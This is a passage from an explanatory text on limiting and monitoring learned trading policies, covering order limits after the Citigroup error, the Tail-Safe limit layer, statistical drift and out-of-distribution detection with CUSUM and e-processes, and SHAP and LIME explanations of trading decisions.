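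A trading error at Citigroup shows how soft blocks can fail and why the total size of an order needs its own limit. On 2 May 2022 a trader meant to create a basket of shares worth US$58 million but typed the number into the wrong field and created one worth US$444 billion. The FCA (2024) found that a pop-up window listed 711 warnings but displayed only the first 18 lines, and that the trader overrode all the soft ones. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks, but no hard block applied to the total value of the basket.

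Financial Institutions News' *FCA and PRA fine £60m for failures in trading systems and controls* (2024) reports that Citigroup's controls stopped US$255 billion of a mistaken US$444 billion order. The other US$189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold US$1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The FCA also found that Citigroup's real-time monitoring escalated the alerts too slowly. A person made this error and no learned policy was involved, but a learned execution policy given the wrong total would also start trading it.

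ESMA therefore expects limits on both the *parent order*, which is the full amount to trade, and the *child orders*, the slices that an algorithm sends to the market. Suppose the desk that had to buy 12,000 shares caps each slice at 500. If someone enters 1,200,000 by mistake, the algorithm can send 2,400 slices that all pass the cap. A limit on the parent order stops this at the start. But even when the parent order is correct, the algorithm may get stuck in a loop and keep sending slices after it has bought all 12,000 shares. To catch this, ESMA also expects a running check that the slices together don't exceed the parent order.

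### Tail-Safe: a limit layer that explains its corrections

A simple cap can stop an order or cut it to size, but a hedging desk may have a dozen limits that interact. Zhang's Tail-Safe design handles them together. A learned policy proposes trades to hedge a book of options on the S&P 500 share index and its volatility index, the VIX. Before each trade, the limit layer solves a *quadratic program*, a standard optimisation problem with a fast solution, to find a permitted trade close to the proposal. It chooses the trade u that minimises

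½(u − p)ᵀH(u − p) + cᵀu + ρ · (total slack)

Here p is the policy's proposal, H weights departures from it in each instrument, and c is trading costs. *Slack* is the amount by which the program has to break a limit when no trade satisfies every limit. The number ρ is very large, so the program uses slack only as a last resort.

The trade must stay between a smallest and a largest size and can't differ too much from the previous trade, which is the *rate limit*. The exposure after the trade must lie within a band around a target. A check that Zhang calls a gate requires the trade's direction to agree with a set of signals. The remaining constraints keep the book away from limits such as a cap on leverage, and only these can use slack. If h is the distance to the cap, each step must satisfy

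h(next) ≥ (1 − κΔt) · h(now) − slack

where κΔt is the fraction of the distance that one step may use up. With a leverage cap of 5, current leverage of 3 and κΔt = 0.25, the distance is 2 and must stay at or above 1.5, so leverage may rise to 3.5 in this step. The book can approach its cap only gradually. Zhang proves that it never crosses the cap if the program finds a solution without slack and market shocks stay within an assumed bound. A larger shock voids the guarantee.

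Suppose there is one stock to trade, H is 1 and costs are zero. The policy bought 100 shares in the last step and now proposes to buy 500, but the rate limit allows a change of only 200, so the layer reduces the order to 300. It logs that the rate limit was active, that the trade used 100% of it, and that slack was zero. It can also log the *multiplier*, which is the rate at which the objective would improve if the limit were loosened. Here the multiplier is 500 − 300 = 200, and it is zero for any limit that made no difference. Zhang adds a plain-language sentence explaining each correction, such as the change from 500 to 300, but it doesn't explain why the policy proposed 500.

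When the formula includes trading costs, the layer can change a trade even though no limit is active. If c is 50 and the policy proposes 250 shares, which the rate limit permits, the formula gives 200. Zhang classes every difference between proposal and trade without slack as a minor interception, so almost every step would count as one. A desk that wants to count real corrections should count only the steps in which a limit was active.

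Zhang links the logged signals to people and responses. These are the ones that a frozen policy would produce in live trading:

| Signal | Example threshold | Owner | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which limit is tightest | Exposure band or rate limit in over 60% of cases for a day | Market risk, then trader | Tighten the bands; reschedule trades |
| Slack used | Any at all | Model risk and compliance | Record an incident; apply a penalty; freeze trade size |
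| Solver status and time | Slowest 5% of solutions take over 20 milliseconds, or over 0.1% are not optimal | Operations | Restart from the last solution; switch to a backup; add capacity |
| Share of the rate limit used | Above 90% in the top 5% of steps for an hour | Market risk, then trader | Cut the rate limit; stagger hedges |
| Share of trades that pass the gate | Below 85% during the day | Model risk | Audit and recalibrate the gate |

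Three more signals in Zhang's table follow the training process. The thresholds are illustrative defaults, and Zhang expects each institution to set its own.

Some of the responses need more thought before a desk copies them. If trades keep using 95% of the rate limit, the response is to cut the limit, but that pushes the figure that triggered the alarm up to 100%. For a low pass rate at the gate, Zhang's live rules make the gate stricter, while the debugging guide in the appendix makes it more lenient. Either could be right, because the pass rate alone doesn't show whether the gate is stopping bad proposals or blocking good ones.

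The penalty for slack reduces the reward during training, so it has no effect on a frozen policy. Since slack lets the program exceed a leverage cap, a desk would still need a separate hard block to enforce the cap.

In its briefing, ESMA says it is good practice to retest after changes such as new limit thresholds, but it also encourages firms to update limits during the day as they measure the effect of their orders on the market. A firm that changes its limits automatically could reconcile the two by testing the whole range of settings before launch.

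Zhang tested the design only on simulated prices and a simulated order book. The worst 1–3% of results were better than those of a baseline called "QP-only", and typical results were similar. The paper shows the improvement in charts but gives no figures for its size. It also reports that no limits were broken whenever the program found a solution with zero slack, but this follows almost entirely from the definition of zero slack. Zhang calls steps without such a solution rare but gives no count. Tail-Safe is a useful model for a log, but these tests are weak evidence that the hedger would work in a real market.

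### What the corrections reveal

A desk can monitor a policy by tracking how often the limits change its proposed trades and by how much. If the desk watches only executed orders, it can miss a complete failure of the policy.

Suppose a hedger should hold about 5,000 shares, and its limits keep the holding between 4,800 and 5,200. A policy that works properly stays near 5,000 without the limits' help. If a fault makes it propose selling everything at every step, the limits cut the first sale to 200 shares and block the rest, so the holding settles at 4,800. The executed trades look normal and the hedge still roughly works, but only because the limits prevent further sales. The fault is visible in the log, which records a correction of 4,800 shares at every step.

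In one of Zhang's comparisons, a policy trained to maximise average profit, without special weight on large losses, used the same limit layer as Tail-Safe. It stayed within the hard limits but had worse extreme losses than Tail-Safe did.

Corrections also accumulate much faster than evidence from profit. If the limits normally change 2% of 390 daily decisions, the desk expects about eight corrections a day. A rise to 10% would mean 39 corrections. Corrections tend to cluster, so one bad day proves little, but the desk wouldn't have to wait years to detect a change. ESMA expects firms to count how often each limit triggers and to use the counts when they review the limits. The same counts can help firms review the policy, provided they include trades the limits reduced as well as those they stopped.

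A desk needs a normal range for these numbers, preferably one for each type of market. In Zhang's simulations, the exposure band and rate limit were most often the tightest constraints when options were about to expire, and the gate intervened more when volatility jumped. Correction sizes need careful interpretation if the policy trained behind the same limits. When the rate limit allows at most 300 shares, proposals of 500 and 5,000 lead to the same trade and the same reward. Zhang's training penalises slack but not ordinary corrections, so even a healthy policy may have learned to propose trades far above the limit.

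When corrections increase, the desk can use the log to help find out whether the limits or the proposals changed. It can run last month's proposals, with their recorded states, through today's limits, and today's proposals through last month's limits. If today's limits would change 10% of last month's proposals, when last month's limits changed only 2% of them, the limits have become stricter. If last month's limits would change 10% of today's proposals, the policy or the states it encounters have changed.

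## Detecting that the policy's behaviour has changed

The log of corrections is one place to notice a change, but a policy can start acting differently without reaching any limit. A desk can also look for change in the states the policy meets, in its actions and in the results. *Input drift* is a change in the distribution of states, for example when a stock becomes more volatile. *Action drift* is a change in the distribution of actions, as when the invented agent keeps its position in 75% of minutes instead of 70%. Results include profit, trading costs and the share of orders that fill. The desk should measure each separately, because the combination narrows down the cause:

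| Inputs | Actions | Results | Where to look first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed | Changed | Any | The market, or a fault in the data feed |
| Unchanged | Changed | Any | The software, the deployed version, or an input that no monitor covers |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Worse | Fills, costs, other traders' reactions, or a signal that no longer predicts prices |
| Changed | Unchanged | Any | Whether the policy responds to the changed input at all |

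Actions here are the trades the policy proposes, since limits can make the executed trades look normal even when the proposed ones are not. A change in attributions, which measure how much each input contributed to a decision, may also signal that the policy's behaviour has changed.

### Why a frozen policy's actions change

A frozen policy is a fixed function π(a|x), which gives the probability of action a for input x, including any memory the policy keeps. The share of decisions in which it takes action a is

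P(a) = Σₓ P(x) · π(a|x)

where P(x) is how often the policy meets x. The parameters behind π don't change, so the policy's response to a given state can't drift. Apart from chance, action drift must come from new states, from a data fault that alters the inputs, or from a fault in the software that runs the policy. A policy that keeps learning is different, because every update can change π.

Suppose an agent keeps its position in 80% of quiet minutes and 50% of busy ones. If two-thirds of minutes are quiet, the overall rate is 70%. If the market calms down and five-sixths are quiet, the rate rises to 75%, although the agent responds to each kind of minute as before. The desk can check whether this explains a rise by calculating the rates for quiet and busy minutes separately. If they are still 80% and 50%, the rise comes from the larger share of quiet minutes. If the rate in quiet minutes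 has risen too, the "quiet" category may be too broad, or there may be a fault. Running the stored policy on the logged states then shows whether the live software still produces the same actions.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five places where a change can start: the initial state, the way the agent observes the state, the implementation of the policy, the environment's response and the reward. Running the policy at lower numerical precision or on different hardware counts as a change in implementation. None of the earlier studies the paper maps tested a change in observation or implementation. Published claims that a policy is "robust to distribution shift" therefore offer little reassurance about these data and software faults, which a trading desk would want to rule out first.

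Wibowo and colleagues also show that two changes can hide each other. In a trading version of their example, buyers outnumber sellers in 70% of minutes, so the buy signal is positive 70% of the time. Later, sellers outnumber buyers in 70% of minutes, but a software update also reverses the sign of the signal. The agent still receives a positive signal 70% of the time and buys about as often, but now it buys when sellers outnumber buyers. Its inputs and actions could both look normal to monitors. Recalculating the signal from the exchange's own record would expose the fault.

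### Measuring how far the actions have moved

Let q(a) be the share of reference decisions with action a, and p(a) the share of live decisions. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is

D(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) · ln(p(a)/q(a))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Swapping p and q changes its value. The *population stability index* (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, adds the two versions together:

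PSI = Σₐ (p(a) − q(a)) · ln(p(a)/q(a)) = D(p‖q) + D(q‖p)

When the invented agent's hold rate, the share of minutes in which it keeps its position, rises from 70% to 75%, the divergence is 0.0062 and the PSI is 0.013. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable, so the hold rate would have to reach about 83% to be flagged. The rule also ignores the number of decisions. With only 20 independent decisions, the PSI exceeds 0.1 by chance alone about 15% of the time. A desk can set a better threshold by calculating the PSI for each ordinary day in its reference record and choosing a level that few of those days exceed.

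For actions on a continuous scale, the desk can sort trade sizes into bins or compare fitted distributions. A large distance shows only that the behaviour differs from the reference. For example, Fathi and Hientzsch compared a learned hedger with a delta hedge (standard deviations of 9.4 and 12.4, respectively). If both distributions were normal with mean zero, the PSI would be 0.16, which exceeds the rule-of-thumb limit even though the learned hedger's departures from the delta hedge saved money.

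Both measures become infinite if the policy takes an action that never occurs in the reference, so analysts usually add a small count to every category. Neither measure depends on how far apart the actions are. If "buy 200 shares" and "sell 1,000 shares" were equally common before, moving some decisions from "buy 100 shares" to either one gives the same result. The *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, distinguishes the two shifts.

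*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) describes earlier work that applied both kinds of distance to states and actions together. Comparing actions alone can miss a change in behaviour. For example, an agent that used to buy on strong signals and sell on weak ones may now do the reverse, with the same overall mix of purchases and sales.

### Recognising an unfamiliar state

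It takes many decisions to compare two distributions, but a desk can test a single state as soon as it arrives. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a state x lies from the average reference state μ:

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The matrix Σ records how much each input varies and how the inputs move together. Suppose a policy receives volatility and the bid–ask spread, which have a correlation of 0.8. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, d² is 2.5, which is ordinary. If volatility is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the spread is 1.5 below, d² is 22.5. Each value is unremarkable by itself, but with normally distributed inputs, a state at least this far from the average would occur about once in 77,000 observations.

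The desk can set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of distances for reference states that it left out of the fit. About 1% of normal states will still exceed the threshold, causing four false alarms a day for the hypothetical agent.

This distance treats the reference states as one cloud around their average. If they form two clusters, a state in the empty space between them can look normal. A density estimate avoids this by scoring a state according to how many reference states lie near it, but it needs far more data as the number of inputs grows.

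In a Swedish electricity market, the best bid rose above the best ask. Abate and colleagues link the episode to a reform of how the grid buys reserve power, and conclude that a live policy needs anomaly detection. But a Mahalanobis test might have missed it. If the spread normally averages €3 with a standard deviation of €2, a spread of −€1 is only two standard deviations from the average, even if no negative spread has ever occurred. Checking each input against its lowest and highest reference values would catch it.

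An unfamiliar state also doesn't prove that the policy's action is bad. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) notes that a large distance from the training data doesn't show which part of the action should change, in which direction or by how much.

### Tests of detectors on frozen policies

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured how well such detectors work when the policy stays frozen. Their policy lands a simulated spacecraft. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs, then introduced nine kinds of fault one at a time, with 20 runs for each. Runs lasted up to 500 steps, and each fault began at step 166.

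The main score, AUROC, is the probability that the detector rates a random step after the fault as more abnormal than a random step from the same part of a fault-free run. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The table lists six of the nine faults and the detector with the highest AUROC for each. The trading counterparts are analogies and do not come from the benchmark.

| Simulated fault | Trading counterpart | Best detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged when it catches 95% of faulty ones |
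| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some inputs shuffled across time | Mixed-up data fields | Statistics over a recent window | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sudden shift in all inputs | New market regime | Density estimate | 0.997 | 1% |
| Action sticks, whatever the policy chooses | Faulty order router | Density estimate | 0.919 | 51% |
| Environment's response changes gradually | Orders slowly move prices more | Transition model | 0.869 | 49% |
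| Inputs arrive late | Stale price feed | Transition model | 0.697 | 85% |
| Response changes for one action only | Buying moves prices more, selling doesn't | Transition model | 0.636 | 88% |

A *transition model* predicts the next state from the current state and action, and its prediction error is the abnormality score. In the earlier example of lost confirmations, the hypothetical agent buys but its next state still shows a flat position. A test of states alone would miss the problem because a flat position is familiar, but remaining flat after buying is an unusual transition.

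The result for late inputs supports using simple checks. Old prices look plausible because they were once correct, and when set to catch 95% of the faulty steps, even the best detector also flagged most of the normal ones. Comparing timestamps, as in the invented agent's specification, detects a stale feed directly.

A detector can also have a high AUROC and still raise the alarm far too late. The transition model had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but took an average of 272 of the 334 remaining steps to raise the alarm, because its threshold was the highest score seen in held-out normal data. The window statistics had an average AUROC of 0.839 and took 49 steps.

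Steps after a fault need to be compared with the same part of a normal run. One detector scored 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps after the fault with earlier steps of the same run, but only 0.539 when they used matched steps from normal runs. The first score was high because the detector's output tended to rise as a run went on. Spreads and volumes also follow a daily pattern, so a desk should compare the last ten minutes of trading with the same ten minutes on other days.

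*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) is a larger follow-up with more encouraging results. It tested 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each task and four kinds of fault. The paper's new detector uses one model to predict the next state and another to recover the previous one. It compares the likelihoods the two models give to the observed transition, measures how unusual the result is for that point in a run, and averages the last 20 scores. The detector had the highest AUROC, 0.958, and flagged 12.8% of normal steps when set to catch 95% of faulty ones.

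They then tested which parts of the detector had helped. The version with only the forward model had an AUROC statistically indistinguishable from the full detector's and detected faults sooner, so they recommend the simpler version. At a medium fault severity, averaging 20 scores instead of using one added 0.040 to the AUROC, and adjusting for the point in the run added 0.009. Across all severities, including the action in the model added 0.010. In an early trial with one policy and no matching, that benefit had appeared to be 0.09.

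At 390 decisions a day, flagging 12.8% of normal steps would produce about 50 false flags a day. If a fault persists, a desk can accept a detector that catches fewer of the individual faulty steps, because it only needs to notice the fault once. These tests used games and simulated robots whose normal behaviour is stable. Normal conditions in a market keep changing, so the same detectors would probably do worse there.

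### Why profit is a slow alarm

The earlier ratio of expected yearly profit to its standard deviation is the simplest form of the *Sharpe ratio*. Suppose a desk wants to tell a policy with a ratio of S from one with a ratio of zero. It accepts a 5% chance of crediting a worthless policy with skill, and wants an 80% chance of recognising a good one. The number of years it needs is

((1.645 + 0.842) / S)²

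where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. For a ratio of 1, the answer is 6.2 years. This is longer than the 2.7 years calculated earlier, which only gave a good policy a 95% chance of being in profit. The formula assumes independent, roughly normal daily profits with known volatility, and a single test at a date fixed in advance.

Real ratios may be lower. Abate and colleagues report an average of 0.48 for their policies' improvement over not trading, which gives about 27 years in the formula. They also report p-values below 0.001 in every zone, based on about 480 test days. These results are hard to reconcile, because if the days are independent, even their best ratio, 0.61, implies an average improvement only 0.7 standard errors above zero.

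Decisions provide evidence much faster. To detect a rise in the hold rate from 70% to 75% with the same error rates, the desk needs

((1.645 · √(0.70 · 0.30) + 0.842 · √(0.75 · 0.25)) / 0.05)² ≈ 500 decisions

or 1.3 trading days. This assumes independent decisions and a reference rate of exactly 70%. In practice, an agent that kept its position in the last minute is likely to keep it in the next. If successive decisions have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further minute between them, the variance of the average is (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times as large. The desk then needs 1,500 decisions.

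| What the desk wants to detect | Time needed |
| --- | --- |
| Sharpe ratio of 1 rather than 0 | 6.2 years |
| Sharpe ratio of 6 rather than 0 | 43 trading days |
| Hold rate of 75% rather than 70%, independent decisions | 1.3 trading days |
| The same, with correlated decisions | 3.8 trading days |
| Hold rate of 71% rather than 70%, independent decisions | 33 trading days |

A higher hold rate gives the desk a reason to investigate years before profit could. But the change may be harmless or even an improvement, so the desk still has to find out whether it matters.

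### Adding up small departures with CUSUM

A hold rate of 75% is well inside the specification's daily range of 60–80%, so checking each day separately is a poor way to find the change. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up departures from the reference instead:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

Here eₜ is today's measurement, ν is its reference value, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from accumulating. The allowance is usually half the change the desk wants to detect. The sum g never falls below zero, so months of normal behaviour can't push it so low that it hides a later fault. The desk raises an alarm when g passes a threshold h.

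For the invented agent, ν is 70 percentage points and k is 2.5. Suppose h is 12 and the true hold rate rises to 75% at the start of day 3:

| Day | Hold rate | Rate − 72.5 | CUSUM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 68% | −4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 73% | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 74% | +1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 78% | +5.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 71% | −1.5 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 77% | +4.5 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 76% | +3.5 | 14.0, alarm |

The alarm comes on the fifth day after the change, although no single day left the permitted range. With the correlation assumed above, the daily hold rate has a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the daily rates are also roughly normal and independent, this test takes an average of 5.4 days to catch the change, by a standard approximation, and raises a false alarm about every 220 trading days. Checking each day against the upper limit of 80% would take about 11 days on average to catch the same change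 and would raise a false alarm about every 155 days. The desk runs a second sum in the other direction to catch a fall in the hold rate.

A CUSUM is only as good as the measurement it adds up. In the spacecraft benchmark, its average AUROC was 0.495, no better than guessing, and Mittag and colleagues were surprised that it wasn't the best detector even for gradual change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which studies when a language model starts to make things up, measured how much CUSUM and a better underlying score each reduced the detection delay. It set all the detectors to the same average time between false alarms, which a fair comparison of delays requires. Adding up scores with CUSUM cut the delay by 4.5 tokens (the word fragments in which such models write), while a better underlying score cut it by 12.9.

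### Tests that allow constant checking

The 500-decision calculation assumed a single test at a fixed time. A live monitor tests repeatedly, and each test is another chance for a false alarm. If a desk applies a two-sided 5% test to its growing record at ten equally spaced times, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With a hundred tests, it is about 37%.

A sequential test called an *e-process* avoids this. It works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. The stake is multiplied by 0.75/0.70 = 1.071 each time the invented agent keeps its position, and by 0.25/0.30 = 0.833 each time the agent changes position. If the true hold rate is still 70%, the bet is fair, because 0.70 · 1.071 + 0.30 · 0.833 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the stake in a fair bet then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The desk can therefore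 check every minute and raise the alarm at 100. If the hold rate has risen to 75%, the stake typically reaches 100 after about 750 decisions, or 1.9 days.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a more general bet, which multiplies the stake by

exp(λX − λ²/8)

at each step. For the invented agent, X is 0.3 when it keeps its position and −0.7 when it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor may adjust λ as it goes, but only from past data. With the best fixed λ for a rise to 75%, which is 0.2, the stake takes about 920 decisions to reach 100. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains why multiplication is allowed: such evidence from different times stays valid when combined, even if the results so far determine when the test stops. Ordinary p-values lose their validity in that case.

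Correlation between consecutive minutes can break the guarantee, however. The bet is fair only if the agent has a 70% chance of keeping its position whatever it did before. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 85% after a minute in which it kept its position, so the monitor's bets can win for long stretches even though the policy hasn't changed. The desk can set the odds for each minute based on what the agent did in the previous one, or bet once a day on the daily rate.

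The stake also shrinks while the policy behaves normally. After 20 normal days, it is typically so low that it takes about 21 days to return to 1 once the hold rate rises to 75%. A CUSUM avoids this problem because it never falls below zero, though it will eventually raise a false alarm. A desk could instead start a new bet every week. With a 1% false-alarm risk per bet, it should expect at most one false alarm in about two years.

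### False alarms from many monitors

Suppose a desk runs 40 independent monitors, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day. The chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%

so staff would face one on about a third of days, and about 100 false alarms in a year of 252 trading days. If four real faults also occur and the monitors catch each of them once, fewer than 4% of alarms are real. People who learn that alarms are nearly always false may stop investigating them.

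To bring the daily chance of a false alarm from any of the 40 monitors down to 1%, the desk must cut each monitor's false-alarm rate to about 0.025%. This slows detection because each test then needs more data. With independent decisions and 80% power, a single test for the rise to 75% needs about 820 decisions at a 1% false-alarm rate and 1,540 at 0.025%. A desk could use strict thresholds for most monitors and more sensitive ones for the few faults that would cost the most.

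In practice, monitors are rarely independent. A volatile morning can set off the monitors for spread, volatility, turnover and hold rate together, so false alarms occur on fewer days than they would with independent monitors, but each of those days has more of them. Grouping alarms that start at about the same time saves staff from investigating the same cause four times.

Many alarms will also detect real changes that don't matter. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on automated risk decisions, suggests sequential tests that respond only to shifts that harm performance, so that benign shifts don't trigger costly interventions. For trading, such a test needs a measure of harm that is available sooner than profit. Trading cost per share is a reasonable candidate, since the desk learns it with every fill.

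### Market conditions and slow change

If the invented agent keeps its position in 80% of quiet minutes and 50% of busy ones, a fixed reference of 70% won't suit every day. On a day with equal numbers of each, a healthy agent would keep its position in 65% of minutes. The desk can calculate the expected rate from each day's mix and apply CUSUM to the difference between the observed and expected rates. It can also vary the CUSUM threshold. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used a separate threshold for each mode, or regime, of the prediction errors it monitored. This detected changes sooner than a single threshold did, with no more false alarms.

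Adjusting for market conditions has risks. A stalled price feed shows no volatility, so the monitor may classify the market as quiet and treat an inactive agent as normal. The monitor should classify conditions using a different data source from the policy's inputs. Adjustment also keeps the action monitor from showing the effect of a change in the mix of conditions, so the desk needs a separate monitor for the mix. Rare conditions, such as a market crash, may provide only a few days of reference data, too few to set a reliable threshold.

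Slow change is easy to miss when the reference moves with the policy's behaviour. Suppose the hold rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, and the desk compares each day with the average of the previous 20. That average lags the current day by 10.5 days, so the expected difference is always about one point, well within the noise. After 100 days the hold rate has risen from 70% to 80% with no clear warning. Comparison with a fixed reference would show the full ten-point rise.

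The desk can keep both references, using the rolling one to detect sudden changes and the fixed one to detect slow ones. It should record any decision to replace the fixed reference, and replace it only after such a decision, for example after comparing a retrained policy with its predecessor.

A monitor can also test the daily record of the hold rate for a trend. The test in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* fits a flat line to the record, then randomly flips the signs of the departures from that line many times and checks how often this produces a slope as steep as the real one. With a daily standard deviation of 4 points and independent days, a trend test with 5% error and 80% power needs about 49 trading days to detect a rise of 0.1 points a day, by which time the hold rate has risen almost five points.

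## Explaining decisions while the policy trades

A change in the hold rate shows that a policy is behaving differently, but not which input caused the change. To find out, a desk can calculate an *attribution*, a number for each input that measures how much it contributed to one decision. SHAP and LIME are the two best-known methods. Both only require running the policy on altered inputs and recording its output, so they work even when nobody can read the policy's parameters.

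### How SHAP divides a decision among the inputs

SHAP uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the policy's output. If v(S) is the output when the policy has only the inputs in the set S, and there are n inputs in all, input i receives

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) · (v(S with i) − v(S))

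The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. The last bracket is the change in output when input i joins S. The weights in front make φᵢ the average change over all the orders in which the inputs could join.

Suppose a policy uses a stock's price and trading volume to decide how much of a portfolio to put into it. It allocates 0.10 with neither input, 0.16 with price alone, 0.12 with volume alone and 0.21 with both. The inputs can join in two orders:

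| Order | Price adds | Volume adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price first | 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 | 0.21 − 0.16 = 0.05 |
| Volume first | 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09 | 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 |
| Average | 0.075 | 0.035 |

The two attributions add up to 0.11, the difference between 0.10 and 0.21. Alone, the inputs would add 0.06 and 0.02. The remaining 0.03 appears only when the policy has both inputs, and SHAP splits it equally between them.

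A trained policy can't run with an input missing, so SHAP replaces the missing input with values from a set of *background states*, such as 100 states from the test record, and averages the outputs. The 0.10 is therefore the policy's average allocation over the background states, and the attributions explain why today's allocation differs from that average. With different background states, the same decision would have different attributions.

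Filling gaps can also produce states that could never occur. If the policy receives a stock's daily high and low, SHAP may combine today's high of €80 with a background low of €95. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Causal SHAP, a variant that accounts for dependencies between inputs, and cites results in its favour. The more common Kernel SHAP ignores these dependencies in its usual form.

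### How LIME explains the same decision

LIME looks at how the policy responds near one state. It makes many slightly altered copies of the state, runs the policy on each and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a linear model to the results by minimising

Σ w(z) · (policy(z) − b − a₁z₁ − … − aₙzₙ)²

where z is an altered state, w(z) is its weight, and the coefficients a₁ to aₙ are the explanation. If the coefficient for a price is 2, then near this state a rise of 0.01 in that price increases the allocation by about 0.02.

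LIME's explanation depends on how much it alters the inputs. Suppose the invented agent goes long whenever its buy signal is above 0.6, and the signal is now 0.8. If LIME alters the signal by at most 0.1, the agent goes long every time and the signal's coefficient is zero. If LIME alters it by up to 0.5, some copies fall below 0.6 and the coefficient is positive. A trader who sees the zero could wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the signal. SHAP would give the signal credit, provided that the background includes signals below 0.6.

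Neither method follows a decision back in time. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, point out that LIME explains one-shot decisions, whereas a learned agent makes a sequence of them. The invented agent illustrates the difference. Let the explained output be the probability of long minus the probability of short, with a background average of zero:

| Input | 10:42, flat, goes long | 10:50, long, stays long |
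| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy signal | +0.58 | +0.05 |
| Current position | +0.04 | +0.47 |
| Volatility | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Time of day | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Output | 0.65 | 0.55 |

By 10:50 the signal has faded, and the agent stays long mainly because it is already long. This is correct behaviour in a no-trade region, but the attribution doesn't explain how the agent came to be long. To find out, a reviewer has to go back to the decision at 10:42.

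### What global importance adds

*Global feature importance* measures how much an input matters over many decisions. A common measure is the average absolute value of the input's attributions, because positive and negative attributions can cancel in a signed average. If the buy signal adds 0.3 in half of all minutes and subtracts 0.3 in the other half, its signed average is zero even though it affects every decision.

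But an average that ignores signs can't show whether the policy responds in the right direction. The buy signal could have the same global importance whether the policy bought or sold when the signal was strong. A third view shows the direction. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), which concerns industrial air compressors, also plots each input's SHAP values against its raw values. For the invented agent, the plot for the buy signal should slope upwards, in line with the specification's statement that a stronger signal doesn't reduce buying.

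### Explanations of training and explanations of trading

A *training-time explanation* is an account of what the policy learned, drawn from its training data or its internal structure. A *trading-time explanation* is an account of a particular decision the trained policy made while trading. A designer may establish before launch that the invented agent responds mainly to its buy signal, but that finding doesn't explain why the agent stayed flat at 14:35 one Tuesday when the signal was strong.

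De la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2024) found four earlier methods for explaining learned portfolio policies. In *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning agent*, they wrote that all four explain the model at training time and can't monitor its predictions at trading time. They claimed that their own approach can track "whether the policy is acting as it is expected or not". A revised version in PLOS ONE (de-la-Rica-Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca, 2025) repeats the claim.

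The distinction is useful, but the four earlier papers don't fit it well.

In *AlphaStock*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a policy that scores more than 1,000 US stocks each month, buys the quarter with the highest scores and shorts the quarter with the lowest. Its inputs include twelve months of past price changes, volatility and trading volume. To explain the policy, they calculated the derivative of a stock's score with respect to each input, which is how much the score changes when that input changes slightly. Price rises 9 to 11 months earlier increased the score, rises in the last 8 months lowered it, and higher volatility always lowered it.

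These results are averages over many stocks and months, and Wang and colleagues don't state which years they cover, which makes the training-time label understandable. But their formula gives the derivative for any single state, so a desk could calculate it for today's decision. A more serious limitation is that the derivative explains a stock's score but not the trade, because the score can rise a little without moving the stock into the top quarter.

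In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*, Guan and Liu (2021) trained policies on the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index with data up to June 2020. They calculated explanations for each of the 295 trading days from July 2020 to the start of September 2021, so the training-time label is wrong for their work. They used *integrated gradients*, which adds up the effect of an input on the output as the input moves from zero to its actual value. The output here was the expected total reward, so the results show which inputs raised the policy's expected reward, not which inputs made it choose its allocation.

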